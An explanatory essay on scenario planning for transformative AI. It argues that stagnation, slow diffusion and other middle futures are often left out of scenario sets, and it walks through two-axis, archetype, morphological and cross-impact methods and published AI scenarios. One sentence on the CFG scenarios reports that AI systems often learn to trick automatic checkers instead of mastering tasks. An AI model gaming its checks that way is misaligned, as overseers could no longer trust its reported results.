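# Scenario planning for transformative technology: giving stagnation, slow change and other non-extreme futures their place and weight

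## Scenarios, forecasts and the futures between the extremes

Scenario planning is a family of methods for testing a plan against several possible futures instead of a single predicted one. US military strategists and companies such as the oil firm Shell developed it in the decades after the Second World War. Governments and research institutes now apply it to technologies that might change a whole society, and much of their recent work concerns artificial intelligence (AI).

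A government planner preparing for AI up to the mid-2040s might have one plan for a takeoff, in which AI systems improve so fast that they overtake human workers and institutions within a few years. She might have another for a bust, in which investors withdraw and laboratories close, but none for twenty years of patchy progress, in which AI improves at some tasks and not others, hospitals adopt it while courts do not, and regulators amend the rules every few years. In that future, nothing would trigger either plan, but her department would still have two decades of decisions to make about training, procurement and regulation.

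Published work can also leave non-extreme futures undeveloped. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed predictions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work at human level, for the research organisation RAND. They name a "sustained stagnation scenario" that could result from a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash or regulation, but say that they do not develop it in detail. They reasonably explain that under stagnation the date of AGI would matter less, and analysts would need the economics of innovation more than the methods under review. But planners who take their scenarios from such reviews will also lack a detailed stagnation scenario.

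### Forecasts, scenarios and scenario forecasts

A forecast gives the probability of an event or a value by a given date. "There is a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2030" is a forecast, and after 2030 anyone can check whether AGI came. A scenario describes one way the future could unfold, with or without a probability. Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group, defines a scenario more formally as a combination of parameters, each set to a particular value, often with a story attached. The group cites the economist Anton Korinek, who used one parameter, the time until AGI, with three values: about five years, about twenty years, and "business as usual".

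A scenario set is the group of scenarios that a planner considers together. A scenario's weight is the probability she gives it, if she gives it one. The weight applies to the whole class of futures the scenario represents rather than to the exact story, which becomes less probable with every added detail. For example, the chance that AGI arrives exactly as a twenty-page narrative describes is close to zero, but the chance that it arrives in about five years, by any route, may be substantial.

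Forecasts and scenarios also complement each other. Few plans work in every scenario, so comparing options across scenarios shows a planner which questions she most needs forecasts for.

A scenario forecast combines the two by offering a detailed story as a prediction. The best-known recent case is *AI 2027*, whose writers call it their "best guess". Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez (2025) answered its call for alternative timelines with *A Medium Scenario*, which had a more modest aim. They wanted to illustrate one plausible future and so find threats worth preparing for, and they expected to be wrong about details and probably about larger matters too. The two kinds of text can look alike, and readers often criticise one as if it were the other. Saying that the events are unlikely is a fair objection to a scenario forecast, but it has little force against a plain scenario, whose writer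 claimed only that they could happen. A better criticism of a plain scenario is that the story is inconsistent or that it would change nobody's plan.

### What counts as transformative

Writers on AI often call it potentially "transformative", and they usually measure this against the Industrial Revolution. *AI 2027*, for instance, predicts that superhuman AI will have a larger impact than that within a decade. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, gave an idea of the scale in an essay for *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), an issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. They noted that until the last two or three centuries no large society had produced more than the equivalent of $200 a head each year. They expected a "postindustrial" society to come next, with income about fifty times the preindustrial level.

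This yardstick measures the size of a change but not its speed. The Industrial Revolution took generations, whereas a rapid transition is one in which the technology transforms the economy or society within years rather than decades. A person can therefore believe that AI will matter as much as steam and factories did and still not expect a rapid transition. Sarma and colleagues distinguish capability, deployment and the transformation of society, which may come at quite different dates. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Neither date deserves much trust, since a change of wording can move the answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same, but the 69-year gap between them is much larger than that.

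The speed of a transition is also separate from its endpoint. A dramatic endpoint is an extreme final state, such as abundance, permanent loss of human control, or extinction. Either a rapid or a slow transition might lead to one.

### Kahn's surprise-free projection

Some writers call Kahn a father of scenario analysis. He made his name as a nuclear strategist at RAND and turned to the long-term future in the mid-1960s. He and Wiener begin the Daedalus essay by describing two opposite errors. People who work with modern technology often overestimate its social consequences and become extremely optimistic or pessimistic, while people who think more historically rely too heavily on continuity and inertia.

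Their remedy was a baseline with variations around it. They identified thirteen long-term trends, among them urbanisation, the accumulation of scientific knowledge and growing affluence. They combined these with current expectations to build a "surprise-free" projection, defined as one that seems less surprising than any other specific possibility. Simple extrapolation gave a world population of 7.2 billion in 2000, whereas the surprise-free figure, which also took account of whatever else shaped expectations at the time, was 6.4 billion. They expanded the projection into a "Standard World" and added eight "canonical variations": two in which the world is more integrated, three in which it is more inward-looking and three in which it is in greater disarray.

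Kahn and Wiener used the surprise-free projection mainly as a norm against which to compare other futures. They did not think it would come about, and wrote that it would be very surprising if thirty-three years passed without many political and technological surprises. They concluded that hardly anyone in 1900 or 1933 would have predicted most of what followed, from the First World War to decolonisation.

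Kahn and Wiener's projection rules out "depression or economic stagnation" as a surprise, along with war, revolution and famine, so it should not be taken for the ancestor of today's middle scenarios. They also assumed more or less sustained growth among all the major nations in every one of their worlds, including the disordered ones. They come closest to stagnation at the bottom of a range on a chart, where American output per head rises from about $3,560 in 1965 to less than $5,000 in 2000, which is growth of at most 1 per cent a year. The essay includes no scenario describing how that would happen.

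The same point applies to any fast-moving technology. If its present trends continue, the result is dramatic change, and a plateau would be the surprise. For AI, models that extrapolate computing power and investment put AGI in the 2030s, according to Sarma and colleagues. A planner who labels her middle scenario "current trends continue" may therefore have made a rapid transition her middle case without noticing.

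Kahn and Wiener also blurred the line between scenario and forecast. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, points out that in their 1967 book they disclaimed any attempt to predict particular aspects of the future, yet listed a hundred innovations as very likely by 2000. A later panel of eight experts judged about 45 per cent of them accurate, whereas Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates behind the list. Muehlhauser takes this gap as a sign of extreme overconfidence, though he grants that many items were vague and that no contemporary forecasts exist for comparison. The Daedalus version partly supports his reading, since it introduces the hundred as areas in which innovation will "almost certainly occur".

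### Muddling through, and the futures in the middle

The word "muddle" entered the study of policy separately, through Lindblom's (1959) *The Science of "Muddling" Through*. Lindblom imagined an administrator who has to make policy on inflation. Under the textbook method, he would rank every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings. He would then list every possible policy, from abolishing all prices and markets to relying completely on the free market, and choose the one that achieved the most. If he muddled through instead, he would aim to keep prices level, take account of a few other goals such as full employment, and disregard most of the rest. Lindblom expected an administrator who worked this way to reach his goals only in part and to keep repeating the process.

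Charles Lindblom called the textbook method "root" and the other "branch", or muddling through. According to the summary of his article in *Muddling Through*, a University of Utah course page, the branch method leaves out important outcomes, alternatives and values. Its advantage is that analysts need only agree on a policy, not on what the policy is for.

Muddling through is a way of making decisions in small steps, not a state of the world. A government can muddle through a revolution, and an economy can stagnate under officials who plan everything. According to Pal's *Assessing incrementalism*, one of the theory's basic assumptions is that officials can remedy and reverse decisions made in small steps. They would often have time to do so in a slow-moving future but might not in a rapid transition.

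A middle future is any future with neither a rapid transition nor a collapse within the period considered, so a future that counts as middle for a plan to 2035 may not for a plan to 2060. Middle futures differ in what holds change back. In a capability plateau, the technology itself stops improving much. In slow diffusion, it keeps improving but spreads slowly into use, perhaps because firms have to reorganise first or because the law forbids some applications. The two call for different preparations, because a change in the law or in business practice could bring years of unused capability into use under slow diffusion, but much less under a plateau.

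Muddled stasis is a lasting middle future in which progress is uneven, institutions adapt only partly and there is no decisive turn either way. The phrase is a descriptive label with no standard definition. "Stasis" is a little misleading, since a great deal may change from year to year without settling the outcome. Such a future can include a plateau or slow diffusion in one or more sectors, but neither describes the whole.

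Labels such as "medium" need care for a similar reason. Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues apply their label to a future between one in which new AI has little effect and one with superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The label classifies the future by how capable the AI becomes. But AI short of superintelligence could still upend an economy within years, which would make that future a rapid transition.

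### Likelihood, importance and attention

People arguing about scenarios often confuse how likely a future is, how much it matters to a plan and how much attention it gets.

The value of preparing for a future depends on both how likely it is and how much harm preparation would avert, so neither the more probable future nor the more frightening one automatically deserves priority. In an invented example, a planner gives a takeoff a 10 per cent chance and patchy progress a 60 per cent chance. Good preparation would avert 50 units of harm in a takeoff and 5 under patchy progress. Preparing for the takeoff therefore averts 5 units on average, and preparing for patchy progress averts 3, although patchy progress is six times as likely. But if small policy errors accumulate over twenty years, so that preparation would avert 10 units under patchy progress, the average rises to 6 units, more than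 for the takeoff.

Sarma and colleagues favour choosing scenarios for their importance. They argue that defence planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing on how probable it is, and that people planning for AI should likewise choose scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding. They warn against basing a plan on comfortable futures just because they seem probable, and add that preparing for hard cases often helps in easier ones.

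The warning is sound and applies to anyone who picks a middle future because it is reassuring. The claim that preparation carries over is weaker when the milder future also lasts much longer. Emergency powers and shutdown procedures do little to help a school system that has to rewrite its curriculum for the third time in ten years. A long middle future can be demanding in its own way, which would qualify it for the set under the RAND criteria.

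The sociologist Daniel Bell, who chaired the commission behind the Daedalus issue, complained that people encourage spectacular predictions to attract notice. His examples include a forecast from a cosmetics industry luncheon that the chic woman of 2000 might have live butterflies fluttering around her hair. Bell himself expected that, in its gadgets, the United States of 2000 would be more like the United States of 1967 than different from it.

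In the same issue, Fred Iklé suggested why spectacular predictions do so well. He distinguished predictions that entertain from those that guide action. Predictions that entertain are more fun the less certain the answer is, and they can be about almost any subject. For guiding action, certainty helps and the choice of subject is enormously important.

A set of scenarios can include middle futures and still draw attention to the extremes. *The future of AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), introduces its five scenarios as running "from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion", although CFG also lists capability plateaus among the pathways it explores. This lack of attention does not make the middle futures probable. People may write little about a future because it is dull to write about or because they have good grounds to think it will not happen, and the amount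 of writing cannot show which.

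## How to build a scenario set that includes the middle

A team can leave the middle out of a scenario set without deciding to, because no step in its procedure prompts anyone to consider slow diffusion or a plateau. Planners commonly cross two axes, start from archetypes, combine the states of several drivers, or divide a measured outcome into ranges. The middle can drop out at a different step in each of these four procedures.

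### Crossing two axes

The best-known procedure is the two-axis method, a form of "intuitive logics". In *Objectivity and a comparison of methodological scenario approaches for climate change research*, Lloyd and Schweizer (2013) trace it to think tanks such as RAND and companies such as General Electric and Shell. Pierre Wack, a planner at Shell, described the firm's practice in 1985.

Wright, Bradfield and Cairns, in *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the "Intuitive Logics" method*, divide scenario building into eight stages. The team sets a question and a time horizon, lists the driving forces that could affect the answer, and groups them into clusters. In one example, the cluster for the level of growth in inner-city housing contains eight forces, including interest rates, land zoning and the supply of cheap brownfield sites. The team then names two extreme but plausible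 outcomes for each cluster. It picks the two clusters that combine the greatest impact with the greatest uncertainty and pairs their outcomes, which gives four combinations. The team roughly describes each combination, and sub-groups then write the full stories.

The team leaves out the middle futures when it names the outcomes, before it has ranked anything. Suppose the planner preparing for AI up to the mid-2040s uses two axes, technical progress (from "stalled" to "fast") and adoption (from "rare" to "general"). In her four corner scenarios, AI stalls and hardly anyone uses it, stalls after nearly everyone has adopted it, advances fast with few users, or advances fast with nearly everyone using it. None of these scenarios covers uneven progress with patchy adoption.

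The corners do include some middle futures. One corner, where AI stalls after general adoption, is a capability plateau, and another, where AI advances quickly but has few users, is an extreme case of slow diffusion. Both are undramatic for society even though they sit at the ends of the axes. But the corners leave out partial outcomes, which make up most of muddled stasis.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) used the method for its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* in 2000. One axis ran from globalisation to regionalism and the other from conventional economic development to sustainable development. The IPCC then chose the other details to fit each corner. In the corner with regionalism and conventional development, for example, the retreat from globalisation slowed economic growth, which kept population growth high. The IPCC grouped its 40 scenarios into four families,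 one for each corner, and described them all as "equally valid". It divided one family into three groups by energy technology and called one of these "balanced", so the set does include a middle state, but only for one driver in one corner.

Adding a third point between the two ends of each axis gives the scenario set a middle. Two axes with three points each make nine cells: four corners, four cells with one middle value, and a centre. A team with time for five stories could write the corners and the centre. Lloyd and Schweizer mention that the US National Park Service used more axes, nesting one matrix inside another to get sixteen scenarios, but all sixteen are corners if every axis has only two ends.

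Extreme scenarios are also worth keeping because they make planners consider a wider range of futures. Planners who imagine only what feels reasonable will probably make that range too narrow. Lloyd and Schweizer cite a summary of ten studies in which people gave ranges that they were 98 per cent sure contained the right answer. They should have been wrong about 2 per cent of the time, but they were wrong between 5 and 50 per cent of the time, with a median of 30 per cent.

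Users of the method also do not claim that their scenarios represent the possible futures fairly. They want to show that the future is uncertain, and two or four contrasting stories are enough for that. This defence fails once someone attaches weights to the scenarios, because a planner who divides 100 per cent among four corner scenarios leaves no weight for the futures between them.

### Starting from archetypes

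James Dator, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii, starts from a fixed list of types instead. The Institute for the Future (IFTF) quotes a 1998 article in which he concluded that he could fit every image of the future he had met, in any culture, into one of four types. In *Four images of the future*, he calls them continued growth, collapse, disciplined society and transformational. A team using the list writes one future of each type for its own topic.

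Persistent partial stagnation fits none of them well. Collapse is too severe, and transformation is nearly the opposite. A disciplined society restrains itself on purpose to uphold some value or limit, so that category could include a world in which governments held AI back for twenty years on principle, but not one in which they never settled on a policy. Continued growth is also a poor fit, because stagnation may mean that growth stops.

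A planner could stretch this type to include muddled stasis by taking it to mean that institutions carry on much as before. With AI, however, continued growth could equally mean a rapid transition, so two members of a team could put opposite futures under the same heading unless they write down what is supposed to continue.

Dator's list describes what people imagine, so the poor fit may only mean that few people imagine stagnation. He admits that any such scheme "does violence to the richness" of the images. He also does not seem to expect a long standstill, since in *"New beginnings" within a new normal for the four futures* (2014) he urges readers to consider the inevitability of rapid and extensive change. The list is more useful for preventing a different omission, because a team that uses it has to write a collapse scenario even if all its members expect AI to succeed.

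### Combining the states of several drivers

Morphological analysis begins with a list of drivers, such as technical progress or regulation, and a short list of possible states for each. The analyst forms every combination and discards those that make no sense. The final set will include middle futures if the lists contain middle states and the analyst keeps some of the combinations that use them.

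A single judgment about which developments fit together can be enough to remove the middle from a scenario set. In *Sociotechnical imaginaries of a secure future*, a study of security technology, researchers rated pairs of developments from 1 for total inconsistency to 5 for strong mutual support. They thought it unlikely that security authorities would adopt new technologies while the pace of innovation was slow. Yet an authority can easily spend fifteen years adopting tools that laboratories finished long before. For AI, that pair describes a plateau in innovation during which adoption catches up, and a low rating for the pair counts against every combination of developments that includes it.

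Cross-impact balance, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006, replaces such judgments about pairs with a score for each influence. *Exploring "big picture" scenarios for resilience in social–ecological systems*, a study of the Red River Basin, sets out the usual scale. Each score shows whether one state promotes (+) or hinders (−) another, and whether it does so weakly (1), moderately (2) or strongly (3). A score of 0 means no direct influence. The scores for one state's influence on the alternative states of another driver should add up to zero, because anything that promotes one of those alternatives hinders the others.

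The analyst then tests each combination. For every driver, she adds up the scores that each of its states receives from the chosen states of the other drivers. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, state the rule exactly: a combination is consistent if the chosen state of every driver has the highest total for that driver, with ties allowed. In symbols, let z be the combination, zᵢ the state it gives to driver i, and C(zᵢ → l) the score that zᵢ gives to state l of another driver j. Then z is consistent if, for every driver j and every state l of j,

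Σ C(zᵢ → zⱼ) ≥ Σ C(zᵢ → l),

where both sums run over all drivers i other than j.

The AI planner can do this by hand for three drivers. In this example, with invented scores, she assumes that adoption affects progress, because customers pay for research, and affects the rules, because legislators react to what people use. She also assumes that progress and rules both affect adoption but don't directly affect each other.

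| Given state | Score for stalled / uneven / fast progress | Score for rare / patchy / general adoption | Score for light / piecemeal / strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled progress | – | +1 / 0 / −1 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Uneven progress | – | −1 / +2 / −1 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Fast progress | – | −2 / 0 / +2 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Rare adoption | +2 / 0 / −2 | – | +2 / 0 / −2 |
| Patchy adoption | −1 / +2 / −1 | – | −1 / +2 / −1 |
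| General adoption | −2 / 0 / +2 | – | −2 / 0 / +2 |
| Light rules | 0 / 0 / 0 | −2 / 0 / +2 | – |
| Piecemeal rules | 0 / 0 / 0 | −1 / +2 / −1 | – |
| Strict rules | 0 / 0 / 0 | +1 / 0 / −1 | – |

There are 27 combinations, but only adoption influences progress and rules, so each level of adoption leaves one combination to check.

Rare adoption requires stalled progress and light rules. In that combination, rare adoption gets +1 from stalled progress and −2 from light rules, a total of −1, while patchy adoption totals 0 and general adoption +1. The combination fails because it assumed rare adoption, but general adoption has the highest total. General adoption requires fast progress and strict rules. That combination passes, with totals of −1 for rare adoption, 0 for patchy and +1 for general. Patchy adoption requires uneven progress and piecemeal rules. That combination also passes, with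 totals of −2, +4 and −2 in the same order. This leaves the planner with two scenarios, a rapid transition and muddled stasis.

Suppose she had listed only the ends of each driver, as in the two-axis method. Without the middle rows and the middle figure in each cell, eight combinations remain, and only fast progress with general adoption and strict rules passes. She would conclude that a rapid transition was the only consistent future, although she had not changed her mind about any of the influences.

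One changed judgment can also replace one middle future with another. If she decided that even patchy adoption funds fast progress, she would change its scores for progress to −2, 0 and +2. Muddled stasis would then fail, and slow diffusion (fast progress with patchy adoption and piecemeal rules) would pass, with totals of −3, +2 and +1 for adoption.

Failed combinations may deserve a second look. Lloyd and Schweizer describe an inconsistency score based on the worst mismatch in a combination. The failed combination with rare adoption would score 2, the distance between −1 and +1. They point out that a combination can fail because it is very unlikely, physically impossible or self-contradictory, and that the arithmetic does not distinguish between these reasons.

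Middle states can be more than halfway points between extremes. In its work on global crises, Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* gives world governance four states: minimal engagement, bloc consolidation, multilateral cooperation and thick global governance. The middle two differ in kind as well as degree, and a scale of "low, medium, high" would have merged them.

### What the official climate set left out

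In *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, Schweizer and Kriegler (2012) applied cross-impact balance to the IPCC's emissions scenarios. They found that the four storylines varied widely in internal consistency and that the set underrepresented highly carbon-intensive development.

Schweizer's *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report* gives more detail from her doctoral work on the same scenarios. Some described self-reinforcing trends and others unstable, transitional conditions, so she doubted that all were equally plausible as long-term futures. Highly carbon-intensive futures, with emissions possibly above anything in the official set, were perfectly consistent, and this held when she changed the scores. The scenarios with the lowest emissions became much more consistent once she gave global environmental policy a stronger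 influence. She argued that scenario writers in general leave out possibilities because they imagine futures that too closely resemble present trends.

The future missing from the IPCC set was thus harsher than those its writers had stressed, so this case is no evidence that cross-impact balance favours the middle. The method's advantage is that analysts examine combinations a group might never think to discuss. The IPCC had also simplified this part of the set in March 2000, when it merged two fossil-intensive groups into one at the session that approved the report's summary, partly to make the scenarios easier to use.

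The method still relies on opinions for its scores, and much of the argument for it in climate research comes from Schweizer, who co-wrote both the IPCC study and the comparison with Lloyd. Larger versions also need many scores. Ross and Ross used fifteen drivers with three states each for Germany's energy transition, which makes about 14 million combinations. They had a language model simulate a panel of five experts to supply the scores, and their preprint has not been peer reviewed.

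The method looks for stable combinations, which is a more serious weakness for middle futures. Ross and Ross acknowledge that it does not explicitly model sharp breaks from one regime to another. It therefore suits stable futures better than temporary ones. A ten-year plateau that later ends is a middle future for anyone planning to 2035, but it might fail the consistency test.

### Nine yes-or-no questions about AI

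CFG used morphological analysis to build its AI scenarios. CFG says it started in August 2024 with 25 parameters and cut them to nine, each a development that either happens or does not. They include automated AI research, a multilateral safety agreement and powerful open-weight models, which are AI systems whose trained parameters anyone can download. Nine such parameters make 512 combinations. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and sorted the rest into about ten groups. After feedback from 20 experts, it published five scenarios with two endings each.

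One of the five scenarios is Plateau, a middle future in which AI settles into useful but narrow applications. Other middle futures were less likely to be included, because CFG counts AI research as automated only if AI agents can speed up the whole process at least threefold. A world in which they doubled its speed for twenty years would get the same value as one in which they contributed nothing.

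The choice of the nine parameters also matters, because none of them measures AI use. CFG set aside rapid uptake and job losses as "downstream", mainly because they depend on what AI can do. In slow diffusion, they depend at least as much on other things, such as law and the habits of firms. The team could describe slow diffusion in its stories, but no combination of the parameters could separate it from fast diffusion.

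CFG likewise set aside a global economic crisis, a public backlash, a data shortage and a chip shortage as "upstream". These are among the most likely causes of a plateau, and a planner would respond to each differently, but the nine parameters do not distinguish between them.

CFG dropped further futures at the filtering stage. It left out worlds with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse mattered more for policy and the set had to stay manageable. It also ruled out as unrealistic an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research. That judgment is open to doubt, since governments can race for a technology based on what they expect from it, even if it later disappoints them.

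CFG published sensible reasons for these choices, so critics can disagree with each one. It wanted to help policymakers, who have limited time. Still, *Pathways for socio-economic system transitions expressed as a Markov chain* warns that carelessly narrowing to a handful of cases can remove futures that matter for a decision before anyone has studied them. Adding a middle state to each parameter would have raised the number of combinations from 512 to 19,683, but a team that rated pairs of states would have had only 324 to rate instead of 144.

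### Ranges of a measured outcome

A planner can avoid most of these losses by choosing something measurable and dividing its possible values into ranges. She might take average annual growth in output per head up to 2045 and set boundaries at 0, 1, 3 and 10 per cent. This creates five ranges, and every possible value falls in exactly one of them as long as each boundary belongs to only one range. The ranges include the middle from the start, but poorly chosen boundaries can still group very different outcomes together. A single range from 0 to 10 per cent would group two decades of near-standstill with growth of 9 per cent a year, which doubles output per head every eight years.

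A numerical range does not show why an outcome falls within it. Economic growth of 2 per cent could mean that AI had stalled, or that an ageing workforce had offset large gains from AI. CFG assumes that the computing power behind the largest AI training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau, 3-fold in a scenario where a few companies dominate, and 3.5-fold in a takeoff. It assumes 3.25-fold growth in both its diplomacy and arms race scenarios, so a planner who knew only that rate could not tell whether to prepare for treaty talks or a blockade.

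Ranges and stories work better together. The ranges classify the outcomes, and two or three stories within a range show how the world might reach it. In the range from 1 to 3 per cent, for example, the planner could write one story about a capability plateau and another about slow diffusion.

### Odd and even numbers of scenarios

Practitioners often advise against using an odd number of scenarios, especially three, because readers tend to take the middle one as the forecast, plan for it and ignore the others. A set of two or four has no middle scenario. The advice seems to be based more on experience than on experiments, but the risk is real, since labels such as "medium" or "baseline" make it easy to mistake a scenario for a forecast.

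An even number of scenarios has drawbacks too. Given four corner scenarios, readers who want a forecast can still choose the one that looks most like the present. If the most probable futures lie between the corners, leaving out the middle to prevent a misreading also leaves out what readers most need to know. Three ordered scenarios are easy to understand and to put into a questionnaire, as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey, has done.

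The content of the middle scenarios matters more than the total number, and an odd number does not guarantee an undramatic scenario in the middle. In a ranking of the five CFG scenarios by their starting growth in computing power, for example, the diplomacy and arms-race scenarios tie for third. It is safer to include at least two different middle futures, such as a plateau and slow diffusion, each with its own name, causes and drawbacks, so that readers have no single middle scenario to settle on. A team that writes only one should state whether it considers that scenario the most likely.

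### Testing whether the set is complete

In a scenario set built by any of these procedures, every outcome should fit exactly one category. To test this, the planner asks a few people outside the team to write down outcomes, preferably ones that are hard to classify, and two colleagues sort them separately. An outcome that fits no category shows a gap, and one that fits two, or that the colleagues place differently, shows an overlap. Either problem makes the weights unreliable, because probabilities can add up to 100 per cent only if each outcome is counted once.

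Suppose a critic proposes a 2045 in which AI writes most software and reads most medical scans while courts and schools have hardly changed. This future fits none of the planner's four corner scenarios. Under Dator's scheme, one colleague might call it continued growth and another a transformation. The full grid of a morphological analysis or cross-impact balance includes it, provided that the states of each driver cover all possibilities and do not overlap. Weimer-Jehle's *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis* devotes a section to these two conditions. But if the analyst later discards that combination, the published set may have no place for it. She should therefore assign every discarded combination to the nearest surviving scenario or to a category called "other".

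Timing causes many of the overlaps between scenarios. If AI stalls until 2038 and then transforms the economy in four years, the outcome looks like both a plateau and a takeoff. Planners can settle such cases by classifying a future according to whether a collapse or a rapid transition comes first before the plan's end date. If neither happens by then, the future belongs in the middle. Under this rule, the example counts as a rapid transition for a plan to 2045 and as a middle future for a plan to 2035.

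A scenario set can pass the test and still be useless for planning. Any set with a category called "other" is complete, and so is one with only "something dramatic happens" and "nothing dramatic happens". The planner needs to divide "other" if the critics' outcomes keep landing there, and to divide any category that contains futures calling for different preparations.

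## How to define a middle future so that it can be recognised

A capability plateau and slow diffusion can produce the same modest growth figures but call for different preparations. A planner who describes a scenario only as "AI disappoints" cannot choose between those preparations, and ten years later she may not be able to tell whether the scenario came true.

### Five middle futures and what people mistake them for

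*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), describes a plateau in AI capabilities. This could happen because bigger models bring no further gains, developers run short of computing power or data, investors pull out, or nobody comes up with another invention as important as the transformer, the design behind current language models. The paper compares the plateau to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose sharply between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.

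In this scenario, companies keep making AI products easier to use and building them into other software. Customers could easily mistake the plateau for slow progress because the products would still get better every year. To tell the difference, a tester can give an old model the same tools and computing time as a new one. If the old model then does as well on hard tasks, the underlying technology has stopped improving. A government that wants more from AI then has to pay for basic research or make better use of the AI that exists.

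Continued but slower gains have a different cause. Researchers have already made the easy discoveries, so each further one takes more resources. Hobbs and colleagues point to antibiotics, where researchers made many discoveries from the 1940s to the 1960s and few afterwards. In its early years, people are most likely to mistake this future for an unbroken trend. The OECD scenarios use a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It is the time a human expert would need for tasks that an AI system completes half the time. For software tasks, Hobbs and colleagues start from 137 minutes. If progress continues, this figure doubles every seven months. If progress slows, each doubling takes 30 per cent longer than the last.

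If the first doubling takes seven months in both cases, then after 21 months the unbroken trend has reached about 18 hours and the slowing one about 12, a difference that a change of test tasks could hide. By mid-2030, the OECD figures are 24 days for the unbroken trend and 2 days for the slowing one. A planner who waits for the two paths to separate clearly will have lost two or three years, so plans that she can adjust at each doubling are safer.

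Slow diffusion arises from delays outside the laboratory. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that most software developers took up AI coding assistants within one to four years of their release. Medical systems that match doctors in research settings often need another three to five years for approval, clinical integration and training. Small and medium-sized firms, which employ 60 per cent of the world's workers, often lack the expertise and money to install AI. Experts disagree about how long such gaps will last.

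Slow diffusion and a plateau are hard to tell apart in national statistics, which barely move in either case. The best way to distinguish them is to look at organisations that face few obstacles, such as a new firm with no old systems and no regulator to persuade. If these firms make large gains, the technology works and something else is holding back the rest. If they gain little too, the technology is probably at fault.

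Scenario writers can also miss this future. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption. The office lists this as a limitation and accepts that legal, organisational and cultural barriers could keep adoption low even if capability is high. None of its five scenarios describes that combination.

Governments can also stop a technology that works. *Five Worlds of AI*, an essay by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, compares a disappointing AI future to nuclear power. Many people would say that nuclear power fell short mostly for social and political reasons, and they ask whether the same could happen to AI. After such a halt, breaks in the trend would coincide with the dates of laws, countries with different laws would diverge in how they use the technology, and companies would have finished systems that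 they could not sell.

Stop-and-go regulation is harder to recognise. A parliament might ban some uses after an accident, relax the ban after an election and restore it after the next accident. Averaged over ten years, the result resembles slower gains. But if research continues during a ban, lifting it can release several years of unused capability at once. A department that relied on the average would be unprepared for this, so it also needs a plan for sudden reversals.

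AI may also have strong effects in only a few sectors. Developers can train a system most easily where software can check its answers, as in coding and mathematics. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), the full text of the CFG scenarios, describes two obstacles to extending this training to other fields: every field needs its own automatic checker, and AI systems often learn to trick the checker instead of mastering the task. Programmers could then lose their jobs while nurses and builders see little change in theirs.

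People inside the affected sectors will tend to mistake this for the start of a rapid transition, while people who look only at national figures may think nothing has happened. If sectors making up 5 per cent of the economy double their output in five years while the rest grows as usual, they add only about one percentage point a year to national growth, although everyone in those sectors has lived through an upheaval. The useful test is whether the change spreads to a sector with a different kind of work. Until it does, retraining for the affected occupations makes more sense than a scheme for the whole workforce.

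These five futures can overlap. Hobbs and colleagues say that policy or public caution could cause a stall, and that a technical stall could coincide with high investment and wide public acceptance. A planner who wants to weight each of the five separately needs a rule for mixed cases. One workable rule is to classify a future by the obstacle whose removal would speed up change the most.

### What the published scenarios define

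Published middle scenarios differ in what they measure, so two with similar names can describe very different worlds.

| Scenario or set | Date | Variable defined | Lowest level allowed | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four OECD classes for 2030 (Hobbs and colleagues) | February 2026, on evidence to October 2025 | Capability | Roughly the capability of 2025 | None |
| Plateau, to 2029 (Özcan and colleagues) | July 2025 | Capability, use and investment together | Useful but narrow applications | None |
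| Slow Burn, for 2030 (Government Office for Science) | June 2026 | Six scores, including capability, use and effect on jobs | Systems substantially more capable than those of 2026 | None |
| AI-Fizzle, no end date (Aaronson and Barak) | 2023 | Social effect compared with expectations | Some jobs replaced and some gain in productivity | None |
| Medium future, within 5–10 years (Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues) | June 2025 | Social effect, with a ceiling on capability | Large effects | In words only: at least a medium future is "nearly certain" |

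In the four OECD classes, AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Bengio and colleagues, who worked with the OECD on the classes, summarise what AI would be like in 2030 in each. If progress stalls, AI handles tasks that take people hours but needs detailed prompting and checking. If it slows, AI resembles a useful assistant. If it continues, AI resembles an expert collaborator that can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer. If it accelerates, AI is comparable to a human remote worker. Hobbs and colleagues judged the evidence too weak to rule out any of the four, and the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own predictions.

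The classes divide futures by AI capability, so a planner cannot simply label the first two "middle" and the others "dramatic". If AI capabilities keep improving but hospitals, courts and most firms adopt AI slowly, the result is slow diffusion, which is a middle future. If progress slows but firms everywhere adopt AI assistants within three years, the economy might still go through a rapid transition. Hobbs and colleagues write that technical breakthroughs could coincide with slower adoption and falling public acceptance, but they do not make this a separate class.

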